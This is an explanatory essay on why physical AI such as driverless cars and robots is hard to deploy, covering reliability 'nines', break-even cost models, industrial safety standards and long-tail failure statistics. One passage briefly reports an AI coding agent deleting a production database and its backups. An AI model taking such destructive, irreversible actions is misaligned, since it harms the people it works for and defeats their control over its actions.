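# Reliability thresholds and long-tail failures as the barrier to deploying physical AI

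## What does the reliability argument say, and where does it come from?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid. Developers have shown such machines to the public since the 1980s, and many forecasters who saw one drive or grasp successfully expected it to be in everyday use within a few years. Many of those forecasts were too early. A common explanation is that a machine that usually works is good enough for a demonstration, but one that works among people or on a production line must succeed almost every time, and reaching that reliability takes years.

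A warehouse robot that packs items successfully 95% of the time would have about a 60% chance of completing ten attempts in a row without a failure, so it could easily look finished on video. At 1,000 items a day, it would fail about 50 times. Over a ten-hour shift, a worker would have to deal with a dropped, crushed or misplaced item every twelve minutes on average.

### Terms

The success rate is the share of attempts at a defined task that end as intended, and the failure rate is the share that don't. Engineers count high success rates in "nines", so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For a success rate p, written as a fraction, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), which gives 1.3 for the warehouse robot. Each further nine cuts failures tenfold, so going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in every ten failures, although the success rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points.

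| Success rate | Nines | Failures at 1,000 tasks a day | Average number of tasks between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100 a day | 10 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 50 a day | 20 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 a day | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 a day | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 every ten days | 10,000 |

The last column is a form of mean time between failures, which is the average operating time, distance or number of tasks between failures. For cars the usual unit is miles, since driving does not divide naturally into attempts.

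A success rate holds only inside an operating domain: the places, conditions and tasks for which the developer or a regulator has approved the system. A figure from dry streets in Phoenix does not carry over to snow in Boston. It also matters who was standing by. An intervention is any occasion on which a person must correct, rescue or take over from the machine, and a record with few failures and many interventions is a poor one. Supervision can hide trouble in subtler ways too. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), driving with nobody at the wheel brings out new situations that human supervisors might unconsciously smooth over. (Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities.)

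A demonstration shows a system under conditions its makers chose, often in takes they selected. Deployment is regular use for real customers or in production, without the developers standing by.

On the usual account, the long tail separates the two. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. Electrek (2026) reported that Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has shown audiences examples of people hopping a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs down an unlit street. A fleet will encounter such situations even though a single driver may never do so. Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke, who said the company's cars experience every week or every month what a driver experiences perhaps once in a lifetime. Waymo's mileage supports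 this. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 600,000 miles. According to Dolgov in Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*, Waymo's second 100 million driverless miles took about seven months, which works out to more than three million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet drives a human lifetime's distance in a day or two.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the reliability argument has four parts:

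1. Physical errors cost more than errors on a screen and are harder to undo. The user of a chatbot can ask again after a bad answer, but nobody can retry a collision. A failure that no retry or correction can undo, such as an injury or a broken item, is an irreversible failure.
2. Physical AI therefore has a much higher reliability threshold, meaning the success rate above which using a system in a given setting is worthwhile and acceptably safe.
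3. Once developers have fixed the common failures, those that remain are rare and varied, so progress towards the threshold is slow.
4. Observers judge by demonstrations, extrapolate from the quick early progress, and forecast deployment too soon.

Each of these premises can be wrong while the others are right. A laundry robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, so its threshold may be modest even though a car's is severe. If many rare failures shared a few causes, one better model could remove them together, and even a high threshold would not take long to reach. The fourth premise could be wrong even if machines need many nines of reliability and years to gain them, because forecasters might have gone wrong for some other reason, such as misjudging what the hardware would cost.

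### Average case and worst case

Alyssa Vance gave an influential version of the argument in a 2022 essay. Vance asked why text and image generation had advanced so fast while driverless cars, which Google had been working on for thirteen years, were still not in large-scale use. Vance argued that machine-learning benchmarks measure average performance, whereas a car has to match the worst-case performance of a human driver. The standard test of handwritten digit recognition has 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous. The best models level off at around 99.9% accuracy, or about ten mistakes, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Redwood Research, an AI safety group working on worst-case behaviour, had reached about 99.997% with a text generator.

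Vance then estimated the figure for human drivers. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or 99.99999999% reliability. The essay mistakenly prints this percentage with eleven nines instead of ten, but the gap of "around five orders of magnitude" between drivers and a very good model follows from the correct figure.

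Two weaknesses matter more. One is that the number of nines depends on how many decisions are counted per mile, and nothing about driving sets that number at 100. The same drivers have eight nines if each mile counts as one decision, and seven if each ten-mile trip does. They have eleven if we count ten decisions a second at 30 miles an hour, as one might for a computer that steers continuously. The drivers are equally safe in every case. Miles per death is a more robust measure because it doesn't depend on how a decision is defined.

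The estimate's other weakness is that it counts only fatal errors. Most bad driving decisions end in a honk, a scrape or nothing, because other road users react, brakes work and people are lucky. The text generator's 99.997% counts every output that broke its rule, harmless or not, so the comparison sets all of the model's errors against a tiny fraction of a driver's. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has used a broader figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles or seven years. This figure is also loose, since the two rates match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, but it shows how much the answer can change. At 100 decisions per mile, it works out to one mistake in 40 million decisions, or between seven and eight nines of reliability. The text generator's error rate is then about 1,200 times the driver's, instead of 300,000 times. At one decision per mile, it is about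 12 times the driver's.

Vance called the numbers rough and expected people to dispute them, but was confident that humans would be many orders of magnitude more reliable however reliability was calculated. That claim is too strong. The argument supports the more modest point that a benchmark score in the high nineties is very weak evidence of reliability on a task where serious errors are hundreds of thousands of miles apart.

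### What does a nine cost?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, gave the argument its best-known phrase in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He described progress as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is a constant amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work again. Karpathy guessed that his team achieved two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, or some 20 to 30 months per nine. Vance had proposed much the same rule three years earlier, that each nine takes another unit of engineering effort.

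Dolgov's estimate of the work required is far higher. His often-repeated remark that a demonstration is about 1% of the work comes from a 2026 talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, gives the figure as "at best 1%", which may not be his exact wording. According to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), he also spoke in that talk of an "exponential ladder of nines", on which each step takes roughly ten times more work than the one before.

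These two rules are easy to confuse but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a demonstration has one nine and took one unit of work. If every nine takes the same amount of work, a product with five nines takes five units, and the demonstration was a fifth of the job. If every nine takes ten times as much work as the last, the second takes 10 units and the third 100, so the demonstration is less than 1% of the work for a product with three nines and less than 0.01% for one with five.

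Google's history fits neither rule neatly. The project began with two goals, 100,000 autonomous miles and ten 100-mile routes without an intervention, and according to Buteau, Dolgov recalled that the team met both in roughly 18 months. Reaching a large commercial service took about 15 years, so the demonstration stage took closer to a tenth of the time than a hundredth. If work were measured in years, Dolgov's tenfold rule would give the second nine 15 years and the third 150, so Waymo would be finishing its second about now and its third around 2175. But Waymo must already be past two nines, because one crash per hundred rides would mean 5,000 crashes a week across its half a million weekly rides. The tenfold rule can therefore hold only for total effort, with far more engineers, computing and test miles going into each later year. Karpathy's constant rule fits the timeline more easily,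 but he was unsure how many nines his own team had gained. Neither he nor Dolgov tied a nine to a unit such as a mile or a trip. Both rules are experienced engineers' impressions, and forecasters should not put either into a formula as if it had been measured.

Both men also favor a particular company's approach. Dolgov used the ladder to argue that cars need lidar (laser ranging) and radar as well as cameras, which is Waymo's design and a criticism of Tesla's. Karpathy thinks Tesla's approach is more scalable. Although they disagree on which company is better placed to turn a demonstration into a product, they agree that this step is most of the work, and agreement between people from rival camps lends the claim some support.

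### Is it about physical machines at all?

The argument usually contrasts physical AI with text AI, as Dolgov does. Summify lists four differences from his talk. In physical AI, errors can kill people, decisions have to come within milliseconds, and there is no ready store of training data equivalent to the internet. Developers also need high confidence in the system from the first day, whereas the maker of a digital product can release it and improve it with users' feedback. Only the first difference corresponds to the argument's premise that errors do serious harm. The shortage of data could delay robots even if their errors did little harm.

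Vance and Karpathy apply the argument to software as well as physical machines. One of Vance's examples is a language model that takes orders at McDonald's, which serves 70 million people a day. Assuming that one news story a year appears about an employee abusing a customer, and that a tenth of such incidents reach the news, a model would have to limit offensive outbursts to one in 2.5 billion customers to match the staff. When Vance worked on AI for the chain's drive-through, the system could not generate text, and people approved every line beforehand. Karpathy told Patel that failures in production software can be as serious as failures in driving, since one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. On this view, the reliability a task requires depends on how much harm an error can do, and physical tasks are a large group in which errors often do serious harm.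 This reading is better because it explains why robot vacuum cleaners, which do little harm when they miss a corner, went on sale long before self-driving cars could, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill. It also gives no reason to expect every robot to take as long as the car did.

### Why demonstrations mislead

Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving car project took Karpathy on a drive around Palo Alto, and it went perfectly. "I thought it was very close," he told Patel, "and then it still took a long time." He now says he is extremely unimpressed by demonstrations, especially those prepared for the viewer. He considers a demonstration the viewer can interact with a little better as evidence.

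New AI models may have made this trap deeper. In a March 2026 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Dolgov said developers can build a driving system quickly by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model, trained on images and text, to produce a path for the car instead of words. Waymo has published a system of this type, called EMMA. Dolgov said a system built this way will "drive pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a car with no driver needs. He added that it might be enough for a driver-assistance product, because a human handles the rest. So software that is nearly ready for driver assistance can still be far from ready to drive without a human, and a passenger could not tell the difference from a ride in ordinary conditions.

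Patel argued to Karpathy that the next physical machines might need far less time than driverless cars, because much of the decade spent on those cars went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already provide. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, as he thinks the models still have many gaps. If Dolgov is right, these abilities mostly reduce the time needed to reach a demonstration. He has a commercial reason to say so, since newcomers lack the simulators and checking systems that Waymo builds on top of the models, but his account does explain how impressive videos could multiply faster than products.

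People who build other kinds of machine describe the same gap. Show notes from the podcast Latent Space mention a "brittle last 1%" in robotics. They also report a claim from Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, that after nearly a decade its staff can watch a robotics demonstration and predict the next 20 problems its makers will hit. If so, much of what follows a demonstration is familiar engineering that an experienced team can plan for, and the truly rare surprises come later. That difference matters for the third premise.

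## How reliable must a robot be, and why can text AI get by with less?

How reliable a machine must be depends on what a failure costs compared with what a success saves. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a machine attempt a task that its staff now do. Four amounts matter:

- v is the human cost that a success saves.
- r is the running cost of an attempt, including a share of the machine's purchase price.
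- q is the cost of checking the result.
- c is the cost of a failure, on top of the lost saving (since a person must still do the task).

The company pays r and q every time. At a success rate of p, it saves v in a share p of attempts and loses c in the rest, so its average gain per attempt is pv − (1 − p)c − r − q. Automation pays when this is above zero, which means

p > (r + q + c)/(v + c)

The fraction on the right is the break-even success rate. It covers only the "worthwhile" half of the reliability threshold, since a robot can pay for itself and still be too dangerous to use.

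Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the highest failure rate at which the company breaks even, (v − r − q)/(v + c). The numerator is the profit on a success. When a failure costs far more than the task is worth, this rate is close to that profit divided by c, so if failures become ten times as expensive, the machine needs about one more nine of reliability.

### A warehouse pick

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and picks 600 items in that time, so each pick costs 3.3 cents. A robot works at the same speed for $12 an hour, or 2 cents a pick, and nobody checks its picks, so q is zero. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples below.

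| Cost of a failure | What might cause it | Break-even success rate | Failures the owner can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cents | A worker spends a minute putting it right | 96.4% | 22 an hour |
| $3 | The seller has to replace a wrong item | 99.6% | 2.6 an hour |
| $50 | The robot breaks the item | 99.97% | 1 every six hours |

The robot and the task are the same in each row, but the threshold ranges from about one and a half nines to three and a half. Anyone who gives a required success rate for "warehouse robots" is therefore assuming a cost of failure.

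The reliability threshold depends on the average cost of a failure, which a few bad cases can dominate. If 99 failures in 100 take a minute to fix and the hundredth costs $1,000, the average is about $10 and the threshold rises from 96.4% to 99.87%. A developer who watched the robot for a day would probably see only the failures that take a minute to fix.

The reliability a robot needs also depends on its running cost. At 3 cents a pick, the robot earns only a third of a cent on each success, so it must succeed 99.1% of the time to break even, even if every failure takes only a minute to fix. At 1 cent a pick, 93.6% is enough. Cheaper hardware can therefore make a robot worth buying even if it is no more reliable.

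Robot vendors usually quote a single reliability figure. Gonzalez, in *The 99.9% Chasm*, an article for the picking-robot company Nomagic, calls a 95% success rate a disaster in a warehouse and puts the level needed for productive use at 99.9%. Gonzalez is right about 95%. If each failure takes a worker a minute, the picking robot above loses its owner $3 an hour at that rate. But the same robot would save $5.80 an hour at 99%, and 99.9% is the break-even point only if the average failure costs about $13. Some warehouses may well have failures that expensive. Nomagic also has an interest in a threshold that newer competitors can't meet.

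In Machine Design's *Physical AI Hype vs Reality*, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility, says that a robot that gets 99% of its tasks right may still not be good enough for a warehouse or factory if people must keep stepping in to deal with the rest. At 600 picks an hour, a 1% failure rate means six interventions an hour. If each takes a minute, the robot is comfortably worthwhile. If each takes ten minutes, the robot must get 99.6% of picks right to break even, so at 99% it loses money. The threshold also depends on how many robots one helper can serve.

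### A text task

Suppose a language model attempts a task that would cost $100 if a person did it. Each attempt costs $5 to run and $10 to check, and the checker discards bad results before they do any harm, so c is zero. The threshold is 15/100, or 15%, so a model that fails five times in six is still just worth using.

Much of the difference from the warehouse comes from the check, which limits the loss from a failure to $15. Much of the rest comes from the size of the task. A $100 task can easily cover a $10 check, but almost no human check is affordable on a three-cent pick. Even a two-second glance by a worker paid $20 an hour costs 1.1 cents, which is most of the robot's 1.3-cent profit.

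The 15% figure depends on the checker catching every error. If the checker misses one error in ten and each missed error costs $1,000, the average failure costs $100 and the threshold rises to 57.5%. If each missed error costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 92.3%.

Checking text can also take a lot of work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how much of a document a reader must check when half of all documents are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. The reader must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, for a document that passes to have at least an 80% chance of being clean. For a 90% chance, the figures are 7 and 53. A longer document with the same two errors needs more checking because each claim checked is less likely to be false. If a model produces long documents with almost no effort, q can grow while r stays small.

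*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this into an economic model in which machines take over a task only if they can produce the output cheaply and a person can afford to verify it. The cost of verification includes both the minutes spent checking and the time during which an error goes unnoticed and can do damage. Computing makes production cheaper, but verification still depends on scarce experts. On this account, the threshold for text is low when the output is easy to judge, and it could rise as models take on work that only a few people can assess.

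### Steps, retries and failures that last

Most useful jobs have many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To finish 99% of jobs, the robot would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time on each step. If failures cluster, such as on days when the light is poor, the robot finishes more jobs at the same per-step success rate because fewer jobs contain a failure.

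Retries raise a machine's success rate without improving its skill. If a machine succeeds 90% of the time and can try twice more after a failure, it fails only when all three attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the machine succeeds 99.9% of the time. Retries can also make long jobs more reliable. One retry raises a step's success rate from 99% to 99.99%, and a job of 20 such steps succeeds 99.8% of the time.

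Some robot makers already rely on retries. According to Machine Design, the automation company Vention reports that its system for picking parts out of deep bins succeeds on the first pick 99% of the time in tests and tries again after a miss. A missed part is usually still in the bin, so the miss delays the work by only a few seconds.

A retry helps only if the machine detects that it failed, the next attempt has a real chance of going differently, and the task can still be attempted after the failure.

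Repeated checks can raise reliability quickly. *Odds Law* (2026) analyses a chain of checks in which passing each one multiplies the odds that an answer is right. In its worked example, a model starts at 55% and each check multiplies the odds by four. Two checks bring the success rate to about 95% and five to about 99.9%, so each further nine of reliability takes fewer than two checks. This assumes that every check adds new evidence, since five checkers that miss the same errors are little better than one.

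In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are often far from independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%, and two retries raise it only to 62.5%. If attempts were independent, two retries would raise it to 87.5%. A robot that can't grip a transparent bag probably has the same trouble, because the bag's transparency causes the same difficulty on every attempt.

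An AI agent that notices a fault in its work may still fail to fix it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

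The third condition is the hardest for physical machines to meet. Suppose 90% of attempts succeed, 9% fail harmlessly and 1% end in an irreversible failure, such as a broken glass. If the machine retries after each harmless failure, its overall success rate can't exceed 0.90/(0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%, however many retries it has. Three attempts already give 98.8%.

Turning harmless failures into successes barely raises this ceiling. Converting half of them raises it only from 98.90% to 98.95%, while halving the irreversible failures raises it to about 99.4%. When a robot can retry, its success rate in a demonstration is a poor guide to the final result, which depends on the ratio of irreversible failures to successes.

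Irreversible failures are a bigger problem in long jobs, because a robot can retry after a harmless failure, but the risk of an irreversible one adds up with every step. If a household robot puts away 20 dishes per load and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking each, it will break something in about one load out of 50, even if it recovers from every other mistake. For a family that runs the dishwasher daily, that is about one broken dish every seven weeks. Some households might accept that, but nobody would accept a child being scalded that often.

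### Do people really use text AI at low success rates?

People use text AI even when it often fails, at least inside the companies that make it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate is 35%. The rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October.

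Under the break-even rule, a text AI that succeeds 46% of the time can be worth using if its failures do no harm. Running it and checking its work can cost up to 46% of what it would cost to have a person do the task. For a three-hour task, that is about 83 minutes of a researcher's time. A picking robot with the same success rate would lose its owner about $111 an hour, even if each failure took only a minute to fix.

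Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the same kind of data to estimate how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Researchers still delegate work that takes hours, then discard or repair the faulty results. If they insisted on even 80% reliability, they would have to do most of their longer tasks themselves.

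Some of the 46% may reflect a careful choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March could come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The output also needs substantial checking. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. These interventions add to the cost, but they also mean a failing attempt can still have value, which the simple rule leaves out.

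Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents are worth what they cost, since the researchers don't pay for them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who succeeds 75% of the time unaided and can, with almost no effort, hand the job to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Delegating can benefit the worker, who saves effort, but harm the institution, which bears most of the consequences of errors. However, when OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but their answers suggest that the agents are worth a lot to their users even at success rates too low for warehouse work.

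### Physical against digital, or reversible against irreversible?

OpenAI's researchers can work this way because a draft has no effect until somebody accepts it. Agents that can act directly don't have that protection. In 2026, text agents with access to live systems did lasting damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records one of the clearest cases.

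The same rule gives high thresholds for digital tasks of this kind. Suppose software pays invoices without review. Each payment saves $2 of clerical work and costs 10 cents to process, and a wrong payment costs $500. The software needs a success rate of 99.6%, the same as the picking robot with three-dollar failures. Now suppose a robot scrubs the floor of an empty building at night. The job would cost $40 by hand, the robot costs $5 to run, a manager's quick check in the morning costs $1, and a botched job costs an extra $5 to fix. The robot's threshold is only 24%, close to that of the text task.

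How reliable a system must be depends largely on whether someone can easily check a result before it does harm, and undo it if it is wrong. Whether the task is physical or digital matters mainly because it strongly affects both. A language model produces an answer before that answer has consequences, which leaves time to check it. When a robot reaches for a glass, the movement has consequences immediately. Developers can test a planned movement in simulation first, but the simulation may be wrong about how slippery the glass is.

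Actions in digital systems are also easier to make reversible. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on repairing the damage AI agents do, distinguishes actions that nobody can take back, such as sending an email the recipient has read, from those that people can repair if they prepared for it. A deleted server is recoverable if a backup exists, and backups are cheap to make. A broken vase or an injured hand can't be restored from a backup. Robot makers can instead reduce the harm from a failure, for example with soft grippers, low speeds and light arms. This lowers c in the rule, and with it the success rate the robot needs.

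This weakens the first premise of the reliability argument for physical AI in general, but not for cars or for robots that handle fragile things or work near people. Forecasters estimating how long a robot will take to reach deployment should ask how much harm its worst ordinary mistake would cause and whether anyone could correct it.

### A separate bar for safety

The break-even rule puts a price on every failure, including injuries. But safety engineers also limit how often the parts of a machine that protect people may fail, regardless of the profit per pick.

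Two international standards supply the usual scales. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and ranks them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 13849 covers machinery and uses performance levels from a to e. Both scales are based on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that stops a protective function from working. The correspondence between the two scales shown below comes from a guide by IFA (2017), the workplace safety institute of Germany's accident insurers. It omits SIL 4, which does not occur in machinery.

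| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

To choose a level, the designer asks three main questions about each hazard. The first is whether the injury would heal or be irreversible, such as a death or a lost limb, which is the same distinction that matters so much for retries. The second is whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods. The third is whether they could get out of the way, perhaps because the machine moves slowly.

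Until recently, the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, set level d for all safety-related control functions and called for a two-channel design, so that no single fault could disable the protection. The 2025 edition instead gives each safety function its own default level, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. A protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor or guard triggers it, has level d, or SIL 2. An emergency stop has level c, or SIL 1. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard form a separate class, usually at level b. Since September 2026, manufacturers who follow the new edition can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of the European Union's Machinery Directive.

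KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists, described an alternative to the two-channel design while the revision was still a draft. A maker could instead show fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 260 years of nonstop running.

These figures aren't directly comparable to a picking success rate because they apply to different parts of the machine. At 600 picks an hour, the loosest failure rate within level d amounts to one dangerous failure in 600 million picks, while the picking robot with fifty-dollar failures could tolerate one failure in about 3,750. The safety level applies to the protective stop and the sensors, logic and switches behind it. A robot could drop half of what it picks up and still meet the standard, as long as it stops when a person opens the gate. The hourly figure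 also covers mainly random hardware faults. IFA describes separate measures to prevent and control errors in the design or the safety software, and these become stricter at higher levels.

This separation lets factories use learned software that nobody could certify to level d. A simple, well-understood circuit protects people, so the AI only has to work well enough to justify its cost. When people and robots share a space without a fence, the 2025 edition also limits the force and pressure of any contact so that a collision doesn't injure anyone.

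The arrangement works best when stopping makes the machine safe, as it usually does for a robot arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid has to keep balancing and may fall on someone if it loses power. ISO is preparing a standard for industrial robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, which is still a committee draft and does not cover homes or public places. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard may not be ready before mid-2028. Meanwhile, manufacturers adapt the existing rules. According to Machine Design, Agility's humanoid Digit has a safety controller rated at level d and an emergency-stop button that brings it to a controlled stop instead of cutting the power at once. Velagapudi considers safe work alongside people a bigger obstacle to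 wider use than AI or batteries.

Cars are the hardest case. A car that stops suddenly in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and braking a second too late can't undo a wrong decision. Developers therefore can't rely on a separate stop function for safety and have to remove dangerous failures from the driving software itself.

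## Why are rare failures so hard to remove?

Engineers can usually fix a failure only after they have seen it or thought of it, so their progress depends on how many different things can go wrong. If a hundred kinds of situation cause nearly all of a car's failures, a large test fleet will soon encounter them all, but if a hundred thousand kinds each cause a few, the fleet will still not have encountered most of them after years of driving.

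### A model of the long tail

Suppose that every situation a machine meets belongs to one of many types, ranked from the most common to the rarest, and that the type at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a, with a above 1. If a is 2, the tenth type is a hundred times rarer than the first. A smaller a gives a heavier tail, in which rare types make up more of the total. Suppose also that the machine handles any type it has met before and fails on any it hasn't. Its failure rate after n situations is then the chance that the next one is of a new type, which takes three steps to estimate:

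1. A type with frequency p turns up about np times, so the machine has probably met the types with p above 1/n and missed most of the others.
2. The frequency falls to 1/n at a rank of about n^(1/a).
3. The types beyond rank k together make up a share of about 1/k^(a−1), leaving out constants. Putting in the rank from step 2 gives a failure rate proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a).

One more nine therefore takes 10^(a/(a−1)) times as much experience. The table below includes the constants.

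| a | Increase in experience per extra nine | Situations needed for 90% | For 99% | For 99.9% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 9 | 280 | 8,700 | 280,000 |
| 2 | 100 times | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 48 million |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 830 | 830,000 | 830 million | 830 billion |

Hutter (2021) derived this law in *Learning Curve Theory* for a program that only memorises examples. Novikov (2026) derived it in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* for any learner that meets situations one after another, and noted that research on debugging, assembly and repair work had already produced the same formula.

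In this model, Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work holds for data when there is no long tail. If there are K types of situation, all equally common, the unseen share after n situations is about e^(−n/K), so each nine takes another 2.3K situations, however many nines the machine already has. Hutter also considers a very steep tail, in which frequencies fall exponentially with rank. Each nine then takes ten times as much data as the last, which matches Dolgov's "ladder". Every power-law tail requires an even larger increase.

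Karpathy's rule could still hold for time if experience accumulates fast enough. If Waymo's driverless mileage kept doubling every seven months, as it did between 100 and 200 million miles, each nine would take about two years with the very steep tail, nearly four with a = 2 and almost six with a = 1.5. In each case, every nine would take as long as the one before, as Karpathy said, but only while the fleet keeps growing exponentially.

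These figures can't be used to predict a date, because the value of *a* for city driving or housework is unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a variant of the power law fits the unpredictable part of human and autonomous driving, including its rare extremes. This makes a heavy tail plausible, but the finding is about variation in behaviour and doesn't show how many types of situation there are.

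*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) measured how simulated driving failures fall as training compute grows. The researchers trained models of different sizes on up to 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers, then had them drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. The number of failures fell roughly as a power law towards a fixed floor. The researchers saw a similar floor in the models' prediction errors and could not tell whether it came from the task or from limits in their data.

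This result is consistent with the long-tail model but doesn't confirm it. Novikov shows that two other mechanisms, including a mixture of skills that improve at different speeds, produce curves of the same shape, so the curve alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Also, many of the counted failures were just cases of driving too timidly or too boldly.

### Fixing failures one at a time

Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has a simpler example of the same problem. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a car that has an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles, so that it has about 1,000 surprises. What those miles achieve depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

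- **100 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles.** The car meets each kind about ten times. With luck, the engineers fix them all.
- **100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.** The car meets only 1% of the kinds. Even if the engineers fix every one of those, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

If there were 100,000 kinds of surprises, cutting surprises tenfold would mean encountering 90% of those kinds, which would take about 230 billion miles of driving. At the pace Waymo drove its second 100 million miles, that would take more than 1,300 years. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

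Both cars fail equally often at first, but their test records would differ. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every late one repeats an earlier one, whereas with 100,000, about 99% are the only one of their kind, so the next will almost certainly be new too. If developers published the share of surprises seen only once, forecasters could judge the remaining work better than they can from the failure rate.

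The argument's weak point is that it treats each kind of surprise as a separate problem. If one improvement in how the car recognises people carrying road signs removes a thousand kinds of surprise at once, then 100,000 kinds may need only 100 such fixes, and the hopeless case becomes the easy one. Whether the long tail blocks progress therefore depends mostly on how widely each fix generalises, which Novikov acknowledges his model leaves out.

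Koopman doubts that fixes generalise so well. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A car that has seen thousands of signs, poles and pedestrians may still get this combination wrong. Koopman adds that retraining on a known problem can fail, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

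### The curse of rarity

A model may learn little from a rare event even when a fleet has recorded it. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this is the root of the safety problem for driverless cars.

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, each estimated by averaging over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng suppose that only safety-critical moments carry useful information about safety. The effects of ordinary moments cancel out on average, but each one still pushes the parameters slightly in a random direction. When critical moments are rare, these random pushes drown out the useful ones.

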